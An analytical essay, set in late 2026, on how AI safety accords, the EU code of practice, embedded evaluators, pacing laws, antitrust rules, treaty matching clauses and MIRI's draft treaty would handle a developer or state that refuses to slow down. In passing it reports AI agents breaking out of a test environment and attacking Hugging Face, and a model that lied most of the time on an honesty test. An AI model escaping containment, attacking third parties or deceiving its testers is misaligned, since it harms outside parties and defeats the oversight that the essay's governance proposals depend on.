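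Little had happened under the accord by early December, when officials met the six companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make missed commitments easier to spot than they were under the original text. Separately, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, based on the 120 days given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

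A developer that refuses to sign the accord loses only a seat at the meetings where signatories will set standards, and perhaps some public trust. It could keep both by signing and then doing very little.

The history of company pledges suggests that this second kind of company is the more common problem. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the rule did not cover coding models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require, it called the framework's wording ambiguous. Both companies disputed how a rule applied without rejecting the rule itself, and because no outside body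 could settle the question before release, each company's interpretation stood.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model there. Following the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

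OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others signed the code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Because that chapter matters most to a safety accord, xAI's position differs more from Meta's than a simple count of refusals would show.

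The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Meta must still meet all of the Act's requirements, and xAI must still meet those on transparency and copyright. They must show by other adequate means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and they can expect more requests for information than signatories.

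The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion. Gallagher puts the maximum under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, at $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly what Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026, takes in that much in less than half an hour.

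In Europe, then, a company that refuses to sign the code loses convenience and the benefit of the doubt, but it keeps its access to the market as long as it meets the same duties as those that sign. Members of an accord might treat Arland, the hypothetical critic that stays within the limits, in much the same way. The penalty for not signing can be mild because the law still applies to companies that refuse.

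The EU AI Act still depends on companies to tell regulators what has gone wrong. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of software, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. OpenAI had signed the code, but that did not ensure it would report the incident.

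### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside a company might notice what it leaves out of its reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

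Such evaluators could see much that chip-counting inspectors cannot, including new algorithms and decisions about which warnings to ignore. They could also tell a training run from ordinary use by asking the engineers who started it. But they need the company's permission to enter, so they would help little with a company that refuses, unless a law required it to let them in.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the plan. In October it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work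 for other companies. It generally intends to share such details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

What evaluators may publish depends on which of three levels of access they have.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow questions, such as the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
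| Second | More internal information | Their findings without approval, except for passages that Anthropic redacts |
| Third (METR) | Nearly everything that an employee working on risk can see | Much the same as at the second level |

At the two higher levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction, which warns readers without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA.

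The evaluators' independence is also in question, because the companies choose them. Anthropic directly pays a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace its own. METR takes no money from AI companies, but David Sacks and other critics have pointed to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors. In September, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other major business with those companies, and whose pay never depends on what they find (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture might not meet the second condition, because it sells AI services to businesses.

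An earlier METR project gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. Anthropic let METR's researchers study internal data and interview staff, and in November they reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details would show others how to speed up (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The finding was still published, although it was unflattering for a company whose head had just called for a slowdown.

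Evaluators cannot stop a release, even if they report a danger. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers of GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

### Amodei's outline for a law

By November, Amodei wanted Congress to make such steps compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists in detail despite its hostility to him:

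- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block both their release and their internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
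- An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and block models that reached the level without meeting them.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its new frontier models for such work, with an exception for safety research. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

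Such a wait could reduce American companies' lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. If every new generation were delayed by a full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller because engineers could keep working with the previous model, but the wait would then also slow AI development less. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thought the proposed waits would still let progress accelerate dramatically (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

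Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of the outline but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. He does not know how anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept a more detailed one as its voluntary policy. The large laboratories already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He adds that even Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

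His objection is stronger against the reports than against the power to block. A regulator that can block a model does not need the developer's goodwill, but it does need a test it can trust. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project deny that such a test exists. Common Dreams reports their warning that companies could continue to act dangerously with official approval. An agency could reduce that danger by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that an inconclusive test would block the model. It is not yet settled whether Amodei's agency would do so.

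Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. If those last two reasons are enough for him, he would reject a pause even if no foreign state refused to join.

Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), are more confident that legal constraints can work. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, the remaining obstacle is political will. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier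 AI, but none requires a developer's precautions to be adequate.

The elections of November 2026 made a federal law more likely, but still not likely. Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives would have to vote with the Democrats. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, to do better.

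### When rivals shut out a refuser

Companies could try to punish a refuser themselves. For example, five developers might agree on safety rules, share security tools with each other, and persuade cloud providers to stop renting chips to a sixth that rejects the rules. Such exclusion would be ordinary among states, but it may be an illegal boycott when competing companies do it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually refuse on its own to deal with another, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with rivals to do so. Courts have been reluctant to accept good motives as a defense. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress manufacturers refused to supply shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was unlawful even if the copying was too. A court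 could rule the same way against AI companies that jointly cut off a developer for distilling their models.

Safety certification can also raise antitrust problems. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner and that utilities would not supply gas to unapproved ones. It said the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Courts could reject the same defense from AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe.

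A group can sometimes lawfully exclude a company. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the court declined to automatically condemn a buyers' cooperative for expelling a member, holding that such treatment generally requires the group to have market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. A club of small developers might avoid automatic condemnation, but companies that together control the leading models, or the computing that a newcomer needs, would have more difficulty.

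Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that uses its Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, shows how close a safety benefit can come to a commercial one. Only members could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any public system. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral recounts that critics argued in April that this restriction might violate Section 1, and observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Accord members that want to withhold such a benefit from companies that refuse to join would be safer letting a neutral body apply published criteria to everyone.

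Even if the companies exclude nobody, a court could treat their agreement to slow down as a pact between competitors to restrict output, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits on how fast they develop AI, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

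A complaint filed in federal court in Northern California that month cites those replies. It alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI, which would give paying subscribers less for their money. It also cites a July statement by senior staff at several laboratories about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay may not amount to one. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, but not if they impose the restraint themselves in the meantime.

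Officials see less need for a waiver than Amodei does. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that real safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement that treats sharing technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to break the law, but does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates. Companies can therefore warn each other about a dangerous fault with little legal risk, but they would probably need a statute before agreeing to delay their next models.

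### The charge of a cartel

Some critics think a statute would only make the cartel official. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let unprofitable laboratories cut their spending without fear of more aggressive rivals, while heavy rules kept new companies out. It compares the plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, through which the American government helped whole industries limit competition. It also argues that inspections could help enforce a cartel, much as nineteenth-century railway cartels used published rates to catch members that secretly undercut the others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who held that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

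The reply is that law binds every company alike. Amodei wrote in September that regulation applies to "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Rodriguez argues that rules must apply to all developers at once, because whichever slows down first loses customers, investors and researchers. A law also makes a private boycott unnecessary, because a regulator deals with any company that refuses.

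The same rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.25% of its revenue on it, but one with revenue of $100 million spends half. The burden on small companies therefore depends largely on where the law starts to apply. Amodei says that it should apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. But Hot Air quotes a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic started at 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of what today's largest models use, whereas California and New York start at 10^26. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a company with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, so the lower threshold would cover many more small developers.

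However, a low threshold does not prove a commercial motive, since MIRI, a non-profit, proposes an even lower one. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by charging larger companies for the tests and letting any newcomer that passes the same tests proceed. Such a rule would serve a cartel badly, because a cartel would want to keep out safe competitors as well as unsafe ones.

The companies have not looked much like a cartel since September. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic's delay came later, and its critics suspect that the company had missed its schedule. There is better evidence of a gap between what Anthropic says and what it lobbies for. Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that its lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let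 the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make a stronger law one of his top priorities, but Anthropic's position on an actual bill will be easier to judge than that promise.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a different objection, that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but not about the officials who could switch it off. A regulator able to block any model could favour companies close to the president or punish those that criticise him. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal to the courts would limit that power, though each would slow the response to a dangerous model.

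None of this affects a developer in China. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to an account that Hot Air reproduces. American companies already use cheap Chinese models widely, and if a pacing law covered only American laboratories, their customers could switch to models nobody had checked. Banning Chinese models would prevent that, but it would also give American companies the protected market their critics accuse them of wanting. Requiring every model sold in the United States to pass the same tests would be easier to defend, and any developer willing to submit to them could stay in the market.

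## Whether one refusal frees the others from their commitments

When one developer refuses to slow down, those that agreed to slow down gain an argument for speeding up again. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not release treaty members from their commitments when the refuser is not a party to the treaty. To allow that release, the accord would need a matching clause, which lets a party relax its own limits if others do not observe them.

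A matching clause can make a commitment start only when others join, end if others do not comply, or loosen in step with what others do. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the campaign group PauseAI wants a pause that starts only when others join, under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

Suppose five states want a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but a sixth refuses and trains a model with three times as much. If the ceiling takes effect only once all six join, it never binds the five. If the refusal ends a ceiling already in force, the five may train models of any size. If the ceiling instead rises to match the sixth state's model, they may use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

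### The naval treaty of 1936

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave that treaty. In January 1936 it walked out of a London conference on a successor treaty because the other powers would not accept its demand for equal fleets.

The United States, Britain and France went ahead without Japan and in March 1936 signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Second London Naval Treaty. It limited the size of each ship and its guns but not the number of ships. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, regretted in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. His delegation had pressed for a way to loosen the limits if Japan stayed out.

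Under Article 4 of the 1936 London Naval Treaty, no battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 14 inches in calibre. But if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone, even without proof that the power was building anything.

Article 25 applied if a non-party ordered, built or acquired a ship above the treaty's limits. Each party could then depart from its own limits "if, and to the extent to which" it thought its security required. A party that wanted to do so had to tell the others what it planned and why, and consult them on keeping the departures small. After three months it could go ahead, but it still had to send the others the details of each new ship before laying the keel. The parties would therefore keep exchanging information even after departing from the limits.

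Japan refused the 14-inch limit in March 1937, and the ceiling rose to 16 inches. The United States redesigned its next two battleships to take the larger guns. Britain had relied on the stricter limit and was in more of a hurry. Navy General Board describes a British schedule, approved in January 1936, for laying down ten battleships by 1940–41. Britain had started the first two in January 1937, three months before the deadline, and it kept their 14-inch guns because a redesign would have delayed them.

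The tonnage limit was harder to adjust because Article 25 required an actual ship. In February 1938, the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not building beyond the limits, and said they would assume it was if it gave none. Japan declined to answer. They invoked Article 25 at the end of March and raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June. The American Iowa class used the full allowance, according to Academic.ru's *Second London Naval Treaty*.

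Japan had started building the Yamato in November 1937. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The three governments had loosened their limits to match the ship without knowing its size, and the new limits were still well below it.

The clauses did preserve an agreement. Without Article 25, the three original signatories would probably have abandoned the tonnage limit in 1938, or never agreed to one. Britain said it would build no battleship above 40,000 tons, though it could now go to 45,000, and Italy joined in December 1938. But the looser limits did not restrain Japan, and Britain and France suspended the treaty when war began in September 1939.

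### The clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous AI capabilities, has allowed the company to loosen its own requirements. OpenAI "may adjust" them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

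Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to this clause. One weakness is that a company can meet the last condition by being slightly more careful than its least careful rival, however careless that rival is. Much then depends on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it in September. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was coming, but none is known as of early December.

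Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

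Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
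- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

A single close rival with weak protections therefore releases Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any rival that adopts a much better safeguard, if the burden is one Anthropic could bear, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. OpenAI's clause only allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

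*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, defends the change by pointing out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One critic replied in the comments that the policy could have stated such a condition directly, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. The critic seems right about how outsiders would have read the old text, because a right to amend a promise is different from a condition written into it. Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the loss of hard commitments but thought it more honest to break them openly now than silently later (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

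| | Naval treaty, Article 25 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends or loosens the limit? | A non-party's ship above the limits | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | A close rival that cannot show strong protections |
| Who decides? | Each party, after consulting the others | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What happens in case of doubt? | Not stated; in 1938 the parties assumed the worst | The safeguards stay | The promise to delay does not apply |
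| What stays in force? | Exchange of ship details | Safeguards better than the rival's | Risk reports and the company's own safety plans |

Both companies have since held back models, but some rivals, including Google, have kept releasing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to its Astra model's possible hacking ability. By November, OpenAI was pausing some training and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, Freedom Bunker reports.

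A leading company can evidently accept some restraint on its own. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using new models to help build later ones. But Amodei proposes a legally required wait four to six times as long, which suggests he would accept the longer delay if his rivals had to accept it too.

### American restraint and China's refusal

The third step of Amodei's September plan applies the same reasoning to states. He wants the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In November he restated this as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His other measures include cracking down on chip smuggling and keeping a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He also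 insists that no slowdown should let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. American restraint would therefore lapse if China refused to slow down and was about to catch up.

If the United States slows down while China continues at full speed, the time it gains before China catches up equals its lead, however much it slows. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed. China catches up after 24 months. By then the United States has made 12 months of progress, so the slowdown has delayed its systems by 12 months. If it slows to a quarter of its speed instead, China catches up after 16 months, the United States has made 4 months of progress, and the delay is again 12 months.

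Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. On those figures, the United States could gain at most a year without China. Any more would have to come from China's agreement or from a longer lead, and China objects to the export controls that might lengthen it. This estimate may be too pessimistic, however. Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind partly because their developers distill American ones. If that is right, slower American progress would also slow China.

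Others have proposed developing the means to slow down before anyone promises to do so. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, examined their case and found real evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore recommended preparation and left the decision on whether to slow down for later.

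The institute wants a government-led consortium to build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say verification technology would allow agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also want tighter chip controls, partly for leverage in negotiations.

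A Chinese refusal would not free anyone from this plan, because no one's commitments would have depended on China. The verification equipment would still be useful if China changed its mind. If slowing down became necessary, the institute would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage companies that crossed one to move people and computing to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. That response would depend on how dangerous the work was, regardless of what rivals were doing. The institute also wants any measure to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, which would be difficult if the rest kept racing.

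The main risk is that governments will finish preparing only after the period when they most needed to slow down. The institute cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, but several verification methods still need years of work.

### When a refusal justifies relaxing a limit

The argument that one refusal justifies release from a limit is stronger in some cases than in others. One consideration is how far behind the refuser is. Suppose the refuser needs 24 months to build a dangerous system. The members could build their own in 6 months if they resumed work, and would take 3 months to notice that the refuser was getting close. They can then keep their limits for another

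24 − 6 − 3 = 15 months

without letting it get there first. If the refuser needs only 8 months, the result is −1, and the members are already late. A refusal by a distant competitor is therefore a reason to watch it, and only a close competitor's refusal creates pressure to act at once. The members would have to repeat the calculation regularly, since a refuser that keeps buying chips needs less time each year.

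Falling behind may also hurt Anthropic less than it fears. The company hopes to improve the industry by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He concedes in a note to his November essay that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this concession weakens the case for racing to stay ahead.

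The answer also depends on whether anyone can check the refuser's conduct. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of secretly exceeding the limit in any year, and intelligence agencies report a breach in 80% of the years with one and 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would report 80 real breaches and 90 false ones. If the members loosened the limit after a single report, they would be responding to a false report more often than to a real breach.

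Even a party that openly refuses may hide what it has built, so a clause also needs a rule for cases of doubt. Under Anthropic's policy, uncertainty about a close rival favours going ahead, since both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors. OpenAI's clause reverses the burden of proof, so uncertainty favours keeping the safeguards. An accord would last longer with OpenAI's rule, but a member that fears a hidden rival would be safer with Anthropic's, provided that its own system is not the danger.

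Whether one refusal frees the others from their commitments depends on the danger involved. If a rival could gain a military advantage, building a comparable system may restore the balance. But a rival's recklessness does not make a developer any less likely to lose control of its own system. If a careless project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a second developer responds with an equally careless one, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 19%, assuming the two risks are independent.

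The second developer may reply that it would be more careful and would succeed first. Suppose its own risk is 4% and the rival's is 10%. The total risk would fall from 10% to 4% if its success were certain to stop the rival, but would rise to 13.6% if its success had no effect on the rival. Going ahead reduces the danger only if its chance of stopping the rival is above 37.5%, and releasing a model first does not by itself stop anyone. Amodei accepts part of this reasoning, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he does not make that depend on what others do.

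Refusing to help customers with an attack may protect few people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. OpenAI could then satisfy its condition about overall risk. But it could not use the same reasoning to drop its monitoring of its own agents, which Constantin reports takes about 20% extra computing, because a rival's release does not make those agents less likely to attack someone.

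### Keeping a small rejecter from undoing the accord

The two naval clauses treated small powers differently. Only the five Washington powers could trigger the change in gun calibre by refusing. Article 25 applied to any non-party, so if a minor navy had ordered one oversized submarine, each party could have claimed a right to build larger battleships, limited by its own view of what its security required.

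An AI accord could name the states whose refusal matters, or set a threshold that would also cover newcomers. For example, members might loosen the training ceiling only when non-parties together have more than 10% of the members' computing capacity. A state with 100,000 H100s facing members with 20 million would have 0.5%, which is below the threshold. It could still exceed the MIRI ceiling in about seven hours, which may be very dangerous. But the members would not reduce that danger by starting large training runs of their own, and would do better to keep their limits and put pressure on the state.

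The same choice arises over when the accord takes effect. If every country must ratify it first, even the smallest can block it. If it takes effect once the few countries that hold most of the world's chips, including the United States and China, have joined, a small state's refusal changes little.

The clause should also limit how far members can go. If each side responds to the other by doubling the size of its largest run, ten rounds raise the ceiling about a thousandfold. Letting members match but never exceed the rejecter's largest confirmed run would prevent them from driving the increase. This permission should apply only to the limit that the rejecter has broken. Incident reports, inspections and each developer's controls on its own systems would continue, as the exchange of ship details did under Article 25.

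Under the naval treaty, departures lasted for "the remaining period" of the agreement, and Article 25 had no procedure for reversing them. An AI accord could restore the old ceiling after six months unless inspectors or agreed intelligence confirmed that the rejecter was still above it. That would also give the rejecter a reason to stop.

If each member decides alone whether the conditions for release are met, any of them can use a minor rejecter as a pretext for abandoning its commitments. A vote of the members would reduce that risk, but a major power is unlikely to let others outvote it on its own security. It could keep the right to withdraw after notice, with the remaining members still bound unless the threshold is passed. None of these terms would save an ambitious training limit if the United States or China refused it, because either could pass any sensible threshold by itself.

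## Sabotage and force against a project that will not stop

A country can lose its foreign chips and export markets and still continue its AI project. If other governments believe the project endangers everyone, they may consider sabotage or military force. Most arms agreements do not mention that possibility, but the MIRI draft treaty sets out when its members may attack.

### From a complaint to an attack

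Under Article XI of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, a party that suspects another of a breach notifies that party and informs the agency's head and executive council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to judge the case and can request a challenge inspection. If the council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, order the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action under Article XII.

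Five days is fast for diplomacy. Scher and colleagues, whose version keeps the same deadlines, took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They suspect that even five may be too long. An owner of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, before its government had to answer.

Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" when credible evidence shows that someone is building superintelligence or about to start. These range from cyber operations to seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, a party first tries measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A party that attacks must limit harm to civilians and publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the attack to take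 territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

The article covers parties, non-parties and states that have withdrawn. Each party decides for itself whether to act, because the council reviews an attack only afterwards. That gives the target little protection against a mistaken attack. A vote beforehand would protect the target better, but it would also give a racing project more time and give its allies on the council a chance to block any response.

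The standard of evidence is also lower than it first appears. Under Article II, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. That would include a country that trained a new model as large as DeepSeek-R1, even though the original has been public since January 2025. Bombing a data centre over such a model would surely be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to decide whether it was.

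Scher and colleagues argue for writing these rules down because a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because a written rule can restrict attacks that governments might launch anyway. They also want the threat to deter leaders who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them, since warnings about the danger will not. Other advocates of a ban leave force out of their proposals. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed in Persuasion in June 2026 that members respond to an outside project with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

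### Self-defence before an attack

Article XII appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI drafters argue that superintelligence would arrive so fast and do so much harm that states may have to act first.

The usual objection is that international law allows a state to strike first, if at all, only against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and reject any right to strike first, even then. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general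 accepted force against an imminent attack but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council.

A training run fits this law badly because it is not an armed attack, and the government behind it may intend no harm. If the danger is that the developer will lose control of the AI, no state will have ordered the attack that others claim to be preventing.

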